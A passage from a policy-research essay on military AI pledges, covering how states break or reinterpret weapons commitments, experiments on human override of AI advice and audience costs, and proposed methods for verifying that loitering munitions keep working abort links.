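There is a fair argument for recording delays, since a reviewer who holds up a good weapon would otherwise rarely hear about the soldiers it might have saved. But the reported guidance has no matching label for the risk of acting too soon. Officials have to explain refusing a weapon to an organisation whose job is to field it, but create no such record at the time if they approve one with a bad fault. Over hundreds of decisions, that is likely to shift the results toward approval.

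The corrected memo also drops a line about who would help coordinate fielding reviews. This looks like an administrative change, since according to its footnote the memo removes references to a particular lawyer's post, and completed legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel. The pressure on the reviewers matters more, because many counter-drone systems are jammers or supervised defences of bases. Directive 3000.09 already exempts these from senior review, so most of the remaining checks are lower-level safety and legal reviews.

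### Withdrawn, reinterpreted or waived

A state that no longer wants to keep a promise can withdraw it, reinterpret it or waive it. How much other governments learn depends greatly on which it chooses.

Estonia withdrew from the mine ban. The promise ended on a known date, and neighbours could plan for mines on the border.

In April 1915, Germany reinterpreted its promise under the Hague rules not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders on the ground, and Germany argued that a cylinder is not a projectile. The text of the rule had not changed, but it no longer protected soldiers from gas. Within months both sides were using gas, and eventually both fired it in shells, which the rule plainly forbade.

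The Pentagon's waiver of senior review exempts one weapon from a rule that still applies to the rest, and Congress is at least told about it. Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban resembles a waiver that a state has granted itself, because the treaty gives nobody the power to grant one. The American submarine order of 1941 broke the rule outright, without any waiver or suspension.

A pledge on military AI is more likely to be reinterpreted than withdrawn or waived. Withdrawal attracts attention, and a waiver usually needs a signature. But a ministry can decide privately which safeguards are "appropriate", and its diplomats, who might not know about the decision, could keep citing the pledge in good faith. This private reinterpretation would be more dangerous for a rival government than a public withdrawal, after which it would at least know what to prepare for.

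### From mines and gas to software

States would probably break pledges about software early in a war too, because armies that break rules in the first weeks use weapons and plans they already have. The US Navy could change its policy within hours because its officers had thought it through beforehand. The equivalent preparation for a loitering munition is a setting that lets it hunt without a link to its operator, written and tested in peacetime but left switched off. A state could build this setting without breaking a promise to keep operators in control, but the promise would then be very easy to break.

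A country that resumes making mines needs factories, and an army that wants to use gas needs shells, protective suits and trained troops. These take months to prepare, and outsiders may notice. An army could break a pledge about military AI without this delay, by removing an abort function overnight and restoring it before an inspector arrived.

Retaliation is also less effective at enforcing a pledge to keep abort links than a ban on gas. The fast reciprocal enforcement in Morrow's data depends on victims being able to recognise a violation. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but a soldier attacked by a drone cannot tell whether its pilot could still have called it off. The threat of being gassed in return also frightened both sides. If the side under attack found out and removed its own abort links in response, the punishment would be mild, and civilians would suffer much of it.

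Breaches of a pledge about software could resemble the use of gas or the mistreatment of prisoners, depending on who can change the software. If any drone crew with a laptop can load new guidance code, breaches will come from individuals, and neither the enemy nor the crew's own ministry will know whether they reflect policy. If drones accept only updates that a central office has approved, a breach needs an order from above, as the use of gas did. A government could still give that order, but central approval prevents the many small violations that nobody at the top intended.

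The military's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons may be the hardest difference from gas to overcome. Few generals favoured gas in 1939, but autonomous weapons are about to have a four-star commander, and the services have begun creating careers for the people who will operate them. If Legro is right about military culture, the habits those people learn in training will shape how they respond to an ambiguous order or a failed communications link. U-boat captains learned how to search ships from a set of instructions they received on the eve of war. A drone operator who has practised calling off attacks every week might show more restraint, as the captain of the *Salmon* did.

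## Experiments on human override and on the price of a broken promise

An abort button protects nobody unless the operator presses it when the weapon is about to make a mistake. A pledge to keep the button constrains a government only if somebody punishes it for removing the button. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in computer-based experiments with cadets, officers and members of the public.

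### Whether people correct the machine

Operators can err through automation bias or through its opposite, algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject a machine's good advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They switched after 23 per cent of the opinions. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about the technology switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident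 in AI.

But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, they estimate that in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

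The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 per cent of the time when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made almost no difference. It is sensible for officers to trust a tested adviser more, but their caution then depends on the ministry being honest about its tests.

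Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than blind trust, but that figure is probably too high. The number of trials roughly matches a count of every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If the researchers counted that way, a cadet who was right all along would be classed as averse to the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

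Distrust of automated systems can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More recently, in a US Air Force trial, the best of several AI tools drew up battle plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). As such tools improve, overriding them at random does more harm. Operators are a useful safeguard only if they can tell which recommendations are wrong.

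The largest experiment with military personnel took place in Israel, where Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). The sample was 2,015 people across two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study.

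People can approve fewer AI recommendations without being any better at spotting the bad ones. An officer who rejected one AI target in five at random would look cautious in such an experiment, but would still approve four-fifths of the mistaken targets.

The Israeli result is also hard to reconcile with some accounts of the war in Gaza. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes an intelligence officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender and having "zero added-value as a human". Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of this kind were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. In either case, orders and workload matter as much as psychology. An officer with a long queue of targets may approve one they would question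 in an experiment.

In a 2024 Australian experiment, 81 trainee officers watched film clips of about 20 seconds as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun, and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

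In one set of clips, the published estimates imply that the trainees made the right decision about nine times in ten when the person carried a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the person carried a camera. Correct labels did not detectably reduce these mistaken shootings, although there was plenty of room for improvement. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may be why the trainees ignored them. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

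These studies are good evidence that people do not inevitably approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence about supervising a weapon. In the aircraft task, participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 started from the computer's classification. No participant in these studies had to notice a fault without a prompt or stop an attack already under way.

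The tests were also too short for anyone to get used to the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a drone choose correctly for six months may therefore be more likely to miss its first mistake than a cadet taking a 12-minute survey. A defence ministry could test this by inserting false targets into routine training months after fielding the system and recording how often crews call off the attack.

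### Whether voters punish a broken promise

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat avoid making one. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoids this problem by using invented crises. Some respondents read about a leader who made a threat and then backed down, and others read about a leader who never made a threat. Neither leader fights, so any difference in approval is the penalty for making a threat and not carrying it out. Tomz found this penalty across a wide range of conditions, and it rose with the level of escalation.

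*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a replication with 2,004 people in Brazil, who also penalised the leader for backing down, so the result is not limited to Americans. In a separate experiment with 3,053 Brazilians, information about international law also moved opinion in the expected direction.

Unlike a threat, which is a promise to act, a pledge about autonomous weapons is a promise of restraint. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that voters who value consistency should punish leaders for breaking either kind. In their experiment, leaders who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it were punished less than leaders who backed down from a threat. This is discouraging for pledges on military AI, which are closer to promises to stay out of a conflict.

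Voters may also care more about the policy than about the promise. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested this with a trade agreement. Learning that a policy broke the agreement mainly affected people without strong opinions about trade, while those who already had strong opinions reacted little. If weapons are similar, a broken pledge on autonomous drones would matter mostly to undecided voters, because supporters of the drones would forgive it and opponents would have objected anyway. The undecided could still be numerous on a subject this technical.

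Even a real penalty may be too small to change a government's decision. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared audience costs with the political costs of going to war. A defence minister who has made a pledge on abort links must make a similar comparison. Dropping the pledge may lose the government some approval, but keeping it may lose more if jamming defeats the army's drones and the enemy advances.

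### What moves support for autonomous weapons

Public opposition to autonomous weapons is easy to shift. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 and found that 39 per cent supported developing AI weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent when Gallup asked about a scenario in which another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Horowitz found in 2016 that foreign competition and the protection of soldiers raised support. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he argued that it was too early to say that these weapons offended the public conscience, a standard in the laws of war, because framing changed opinions so much.

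Who the enemy is seems to matter less. In *Mind over Metal*, an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, describing the opponent as a terrorist group or as an aggressive state had no significant effect. Information about the risks of targeting errors changed opinions in similar ways across the four countries. Gallup asked about an opponent's weapons, not its identity, so the two results do not conflict. In an earlier American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, attitudes also depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones.

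Herzog (2026), *Too Brutal for War*, found that expected civilian deaths had the largest effect on Americans' support for military strikes. The type of weapon affected support even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Respondents would often accept a much lower chance of success in return for fewer casualties, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*.

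A government that removed human control could therefore defend itself by claiming that machines make fewer mistakes, and for some weapons the claim might be true. The same voters might turn against the government after one disastrous strike. That risk gives governments a reason to avoid errors that become public, but a much weaker reason to keep an abort link if removing it has not yet hurt anyone.

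Officers' opinions matter too, because officers would have to carry out an order to remove the link. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them senior officers, in October 2023. Each rated nine invented AI systems with randomly varied features. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, the main results were:

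| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Control shared by human and machine | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Adversaries also use the system | Saudi Arabia also uses it | No clear effect |

The officers trusted an AI system no more when China or Russia also had it, which counts against the idea that competition makes soldiers abandon control. They trusted regulated systems more, though American regulation raised their trust nearly as much as international regulation did. The public may feel differently, since Lushenko cites an earlier study in which regulation did not change public support for AI.

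The effect of full autonomy was modest, at about a third of a step, and the officers were rating hypothetical systems in peacetime. Officers who prefer shared control in a classroom might still give it up when jamming makes it impossible. Still, the survey suggests that a ministry planning to remove operators would meet some reluctance among its own officers.

### When voters never hear of the breach

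In an audience-cost experiment, the researcher tells every respondent that the leader broke a promise. In the worked model's terms, such experiments measure part of the penalty, L, with the chance of detection, q, fixed at 1. As an invented example, suppose a government would lose ten points of approval if voters learned that it had disabled its abort links. If they had only a 2 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss would be 0.2 points.

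Bearce and Cook (2015) note that audience-cost theory assumes citizens can observe when their government breaks its international commitments, and call the experimental evidence for the theory "somewhat mixed". In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, Potter and Baum (2010) argue that audience costs also require a free press, because without one the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. On that view, audience costs do little to make Chinese or Russian pledges believable.

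A free press may not be enough to expose a broken pledge about software, because secrecy can hide a changed setting from journalists as well as from foreign governments. Legislators are better placed because the Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers and changes to Directive 3000.09. Those notices reach opposition politicians, who have a motive to publicise a broken promise if the law lets them.

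A direct test would describe the same mistaken drone strike to all participants and vary whether the government had promised an abort link, whether it had removed the link, and whether the enemy was jamming. Another group would read about the strike but not about the link. If that group was as angry as the participants who read about the broken promise, voters would be punishing the deaths rather than the breach, and a government could escape any extra penalty for the breach by keeping it secret.

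## Verification: ways to check compliance

Nobody can punish a ministry for disabling its abort links without finding out that it has done so. Inspections could make discovery more likely, but neither the Political Declaration nor the REAIM documents provide for them.

### Why the pledges have no checks

A pledge without compliance checks is easier to sign and can still work. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions do have checks, including national reports, inquiries into suspected breaches and a respected monitoring project run by charities. Military AI is a harder case because a drone that ignores abort orders is more useful than a blinding laser, which few armies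 badly want, and harder to notice than a mine, which leaves evidence in the ground.

Governments mostly check their own compliance with rules on AI weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the present approach as weak and very indirect. Each state builds its own system for following its own reading of the rules, and other states see very little of that system.

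Verification has also received surprisingly little attention in the debate. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, contrasts this with earlier arms control, such as the nuclear test ban treaty, whose verification was heavily disputed before the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Altmann adds that opponents of a treaty have sometimes called it unverifiable to avoid arguing against it openly.

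A pledge that is not legally binding could still include inspections. The Vienna Document, which covers conventional forces in Europe, is only politically binding, but it obliges each state to accept up to three inspections a year. So the legal form of the Political Declaration doesn't prevent inspections. The bigger obstacle is how much an inspector would need to see.

### What an inspector would have to establish

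Suppose a state promises that its loitering munitions will obey an abort order until shortly before impact, and that officials will review each major change. An inspector would have to establish that:

- the stop function exists, which means a receiver and something that acts on its signal
- it works in the field, at realistic range, with ordinary crews and some jamming
- the software the inspector examined is the software in use on the other munitions, and still will be next month
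- the reviews took place, and covered the version that is now flying.

Evidence for one of these does little to establish the rest. For example, an army could have perfect review records for software it stopped using a year ago.

The hardest thing to verify is which software a system is running. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, since switching to full autonomy could be as simple as changing a setting. Even if an army let inspectors read the code, it could upload another version after they left. Harack and colleagues call this the "software update problem".

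Suppose the state has 400 munitions, and 20 of them carry altered software that ignores abort orders. Inspectors choose 30 at random. The chance that the first is clean is 380/400, the chance that the next is also clean is 379/399, and so on. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives the chance that all 30 are clean, about 0.20, so the inspectors have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one altered munition.

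| Altered munitions | Inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 80% |
| 20 | 55 | 95% |
| 2 | 30 | 14% |
| 20, which inspectors recognise only half the time | 30 | 54% |
| 20, altered after the visit | 30 | 0% |

An 80 per cent chance of exposure would deter most governments in peacetime. But if the army loads the altered version after the visit, the chance is zero, even if the inspectors examined all 400.

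Surprise visits help only if the army can't restore the approved software before the inspectors arrive. If ten technicians each need 15 minutes per munition, restoring a fleet of 400 takes ten hours, so inspectors who gave two hours' notice would find munitions still running unapproved software. If the army had altered only 20 munitions, the technicians could restore them all in half an hour, and the inspectors would miss the violation.

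### Why states refuse closer inspection

Inspectors could try to check compliance by coming often, without warning, and reading everything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom allow that. In its model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. The monitored state must be open enough for the risk of being caught to deter cheating, but openness also exposes its other military secrets. Openness therefore has to stay below the level at which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting those secrets, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the deal.

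A deal is possible only if the most access an army can safely grant gives its rival a high enough chance of catching a breach. Suppose the rival needs a 40 per cent chance each year, but that access gives only a 15 per cent chance. No inspection schedule will satisfy both sides, even if both would prefer a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could keep increasing its transparency until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The monitoring would never have to be perfect.

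Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to spies being able to count them reliably. The case of the oversized Japanese cruiser *Atago* suggests that spies were less reliable at judging a ship's size.

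The trade-off is worst for things that, like weapon software, are small, quick to change, similar to permitted items and close to other secrets. An inspector reading a munition's code to find the abort function could also learn which shapes the munition recognises as targets and how it copes with jamming. The abort function is itself sensitive, because a rival that learned how to imitate the abort order could turn back an entire attack.

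The trade-off is milder for facts that an army can show separately, such as whether a munition has a receiver. Most proposals for checking military AI are meant to prove one such fact while hiding the rest.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack:

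1. The army records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device at the console computes a hash of this record and adds the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original, and nobody can work backwards from it to the record. The device is a "glass box" because its design is public.
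3. The console sends the result to a second glass box on the weapon, which has separately logged the moment of firing.
4. Inspectors from an international body collect the hashes during periodic visits. The army keeps the recordings.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for its recording and compute the hash again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the recording.

Logs from the recording boxes would prove that a command left the console before the weapon fired, and that the console and weapon were in contact. They would not prove that the operator thought about the command or could still have called off the attack. To show that the operator could have called it off, the boxes would also have to log the state of the abort link until impact.

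Someone who stole the hashes alone would learn nothing useful from them. The recordings could expose tactics, so Altmann would let the army wait some months before handing them over, though probably not much more than a year.

Jamming is the scheme's greatest weakness. A loitering munition destroys its own glass box on impact, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack, which it can't do if jamming has cut the link. A missing record might mean either that the army switched the link off or that the enemy jammed it, and on a heavily jammed front even a compliant army would have thousands of missing records.

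An army could also cheat by having an operator approve every target the software picked. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for more independent groups of drones than the available operators could control. Checking some attacks at random would also help. But an army could still keep a secret stock of unregistered weapons without glass boxes.

The scheme is still a design. In 2024 Altmann was still calling for engineers to develop it and test it in simulations, although armies already routinely record remote attacks and the hashing software is widely used. A state could build its own part of the scheme without a treaty. The REAIM Pathways already suggest that states consider digital forensics and after-action reviews, and Altmann thinks a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a voluntary measure.

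Voluntary records would also help an innocent state. Germany had no such record to show Britain after the sinking of the *Athenia*. A government whose drone hit a hospital could open the sealed record and show that its operator had made a mistake. After a few such cases, refusing to open a record would look suspicious.

### Software attestation

Attestation lets a computer prove which software it is running. Independent testers would approve a version of the munition's software and compute its fingerprint (a hash). A protected chip in each munition would compute the fingerprint of the software as it loaded and sign the result with a secret key. An inspector could then use a reader to compare the signed fingerprint with the approved one.

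A match would prove that this computer was running the approved version at that moment. The fingerprint itself reveals nothing about the software, but the testers must have had access to it. Connecting a reader also means letting a foreigner handle the weapon, and Harack and colleagues warn that someone could steal an unencrypted AI model from a device. The state that builds the chip could also give it a hidden way to report a false fingerprint, or add a second computer that the reader never checks.

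Attestation doesn't stop an army from changing the software later, so Harack and colleagues discuss two stronger versions. In one, the chip runs only licensed software. In the other, engineers permanently tie one model to one device, so the device can run nothing else. Permanent pairing would make the weapon easier to verify by preventing updates, but its owner could never correct a fault in the model. This would be hard to reconcile with a promise to keep weapons revisable.

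Licences allow updates, but someone has to issue the licences. If the rival issues them, it can ground the army's drones by refusing. If the army issues them, the rival must find a way to see every one. Several parties could each hold part of the key needed to issue a licence and vote on whether to use it, but an army is unlikely to wait for a vote during a battle.

Some chips already have security features of this kind to protect their owners from hackers. But Harack and colleagues call all these uses in weapons speculative, and reliable chip licensing systems did not exist when they wrote in 2025.

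### Tamper-evident hardware

Inspectors could examine a machine's wiring instead of its code. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, takes this approach to determining whether a machine such as a military drone contains an AI and which functions that AI could command.

The army could build the abort function as a separate receiver wired directly to the motor and the warhead's safety switch, bypassing the main computer, so that no software update on that computer could disable the abort function. The inspector would trace the wires, watch the receiver cut the motor, and put numbered seals on the casing. On later visits, the inspector could tell from a broken or missing seal that someone had opened the casing.

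This gives good evidence that the stop function exists and that nobody has removed it since. But Harack and colleagues think that inspecting the hardware closely would very probably expose unrelated secrets, and they doubt that states would agree to it. Covering everything except the abort circuit would help, if the inspector trusted what was under the covers.

Ordinary repairs break seals too, so at any time part of the fleet would need checking again. States can also get around hardware limits. If a drone's own computer cannot fire its weapon, an automated system elsewhere can send the firing signal. The drone must still stay in contact to receive that signal, so an army facing jamming might refuse such limits.

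Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, but no government is publicly known to have let a rival seal the abort circuit of a drone. Missile inspectors have also checked a single feature of a weapon without opening it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

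### Witnessed tests and the Black Sea experiment

The most direct way to test whether an abort order works is to give one. Inspectors would pick 30 munitions from storage, the army would fly them, and its operators would send the order at moments the inspectors chose. Some flights would take place under jamming.

If all 30 munitions obeyed, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in ten of the fleet would fail under the same conditions. No other proposal would give such direct evidence that the function works. The test would also reveal the munition's turning speed, its range and something about its resistance to jamming. The army could limit what it revealed by using its own jammer at a modest setting, but then the test would be weaker evidence of how the munitions would behave in a real war.

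The army could also cheat with software that complies only during tests. Volkswagen did this for years with diesel cars that detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it was over. A munition could detect a test range from its coordinates. Inspectors could ask for a different site, but the army would need to have one it was willing to show them.

The nearest precedent for such a test took place on 5 July 1989, when American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, carried a radiation detector aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The crew had removed every cruise missile except one, which had a nuclear warhead. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, found the signatures of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 at the launch tube. They judged that the detector could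 probably have identified both from four metres away, and that such readings do not reveal the warhead's detailed design. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) reports that a Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector also detected the warhead.

Before the trial, neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a sensitive gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads. People had argued about whether inspection would expose too much, and the trial measured what it exposed. The test was easy because the launcher stood above the deck without shielding and the scientists knew where to look. Showing that a ship carries no warheads is harder, because inspectors must check everywhere one might be.

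The experiment did not lead to inspections of cruise missiles at sea. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union made political declarations, outside their main treaty, that each would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. Within months both announced that they would remove these weapons from their ships, again without inspections. Supporters of non-binding pledges can fairly count this as a success, though the Cold War was ending and neither navy needed the weapons to survive.

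A similar trial for military AI would have to test how the system behaves, because a working abort function emits no radiation that inspectors could measure. Two governments could start with an obsolete drone whose secrets no longer matter. Altmann recommends the later joint exercises in nuclear verification as a model, including one between Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons.

### Exchanging review procedures

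Exchanging review procedures is the least demanding proposal. It is also the only one that current texts mention: the REAIM Pathways invite states to share their methods for legal reviews. Officials would hand over their written procedures, explain who must approve a weapon, and perhaps work through a hypothetical case together.

An exchange of weapons review procedures proves that a procedure exists and that the officials taking part understand it. It reveals almost nothing about any weapon, and it can't show that anyone followed the procedure or that a reviewer ever refused a weapon. The United States has already done part of this by publishing the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

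Hashes could help a ministry show that it reviewed a weapon before fielding it. The ministry could give a neutral body the hash of each completed review on the day officials signed it. If critics later doubted that the review had taken place in time, the ministry could show the document to the neutral body in confidence, and the body could confirm that it had not been written or changed after that day. The hashes would reveal the number of reviews but not their contents, and they wouldn't show whether a review was any good.

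Interest in confidence-building measures is growing. The UN secretary-general has asked the UN's disarmament advisory board to study them during 2026 and 2027, according to a report hosted by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR has also exchanged ideas about such measures for military AI with a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that takes part in unofficial US-Chinese talks (UNIDIR, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for arms control on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and they regard these measures as a tool for the meantime.

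These measures work best between governments that want to avoid a misunderstanding. A state that knows how a rival's drones behave after losing contact is less likely to mistake a stray one for an attack. The measures do little against a government that intends to deceive. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded two weeks later. Its failure to answer gave some warning, though American intelligence had already given a stronger one.

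### Why research on data centres does little for drones

Most recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the large data centres where companies train and run the most powerful models. Harack and colleagues think states could learn to verify rules on data centres with about five years of serious effort. But they rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same effort.

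Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of checks for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They leave smaller uses out of scope and acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. A loitering munition carries one small computer, so most of the layers transfer badly:

| Layer | In a data centre | For a loitering munition |
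|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip computes | Could support attestation, if the rival trusts the chip |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips for checking | Almost no use, with few chips and no fixed network |
| Power meters and other sensors | Compare power use with declared work | Almost no use |
| Whistleblowers | Report hidden projects | Useful if many people know |
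| Interviews with staff | Reveal inconsistent accounts | Possible in peacetime |
| National intelligence | Finds undeclared sites | Can observe tests and capture weapons |

Data centres are easier to inspect than deployed military AI, partly because of their scale but more because of their location. A data centre stays in one place and draws a great deal of power, whereas an inspector cannot accompany a drone in flight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as possible now, except for the strictest kind, which involves short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware samples and is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation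 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously check chip use at declared sites and switch off chips whose use they could not adequately verify.

Even inspectors inside a data centre cannot verify compliance by observation alone, because permitted and forbidden computations look physically the same. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts AI with uranium, whose enrichment level inspectors can measure.

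Networked targeting software is a partial exception, because much of it could run in data centres. Verified hardware there could prove which model had produced a list of targets and keep a record for later. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state might accept such checks after an agreed delay, when the secrets have lost some of their value. A military might resist even delayed checks, since the same servers would hold its intelligence and war plans.

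### Substitutes for inspection

A country's own auditors may have security clearances, so they can sometimes examine military systems that foreign inspectors can't. The Government Accountability Office, for example, publicly explained why the Patriot missile defense system failed at Dhahran, though no foreign inspector would have been allowed to examine its computer. But auditors answer to their own state, so a rival will doubt a clean report more than a critical one. Many countries also have no independent auditor for their armed forces. Legislatures have the same strengths and weaknesses, and the reports that the Pentagon must send Congress do not go to foreign governments.

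Allies are better placed than rivals to check compliance because they operate the same weapons, train together and have less reason to exploit what they learn. A country that buys munitions from an ally could test the abort function itself and refuse the next batch if it failed. But allies also have reasons to keep quiet about problems they find, especially if they depend on the supplier for their defence. Their approval will reassure their own voters more than it reassures Russia or China.

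A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a disabled abort link has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a year, independently of the others. If five engineers know, the chance of a leak that year is about 5 per cent. If 50 people know, it is about 40 per cent, and if every drone crew knows, a leak is almost certain. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but unreliable, because a government can restrict the secret to a few loyal people. Exposure can also depend on chance. Coe and Vaynman note that outsiders discovered much of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

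Wreckage is the only source of evidence that becomes more plentiful in war. An engineer with a downed drone can see whether it has a receiver, but can learn much less about its settings, because the memory may have burned or its owner may have encrypted it. Harack and colleagues want a drone's software fingerprint to survive a crash without exposing the model, but nobody has built such a mechanism for weapons. The enemy usually collects the wreckage, and other governments may not believe its account unless neutral experts can examine the parts.

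Wreckage and leaks can reveal that a state has removed receivers from a whole class of drone, but probably not that it disabled them on a few hundred drones for one offensive.

### Whether partial checks are enough

Fujimoto and Benz make a strong case for doubting that compliance can be verified. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but no comparable measurement can reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biology, where many companies and laboratories do work that could serve peaceful or military ends. Governments have never agreed on a formal way to verify compliance with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme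 after joining it.

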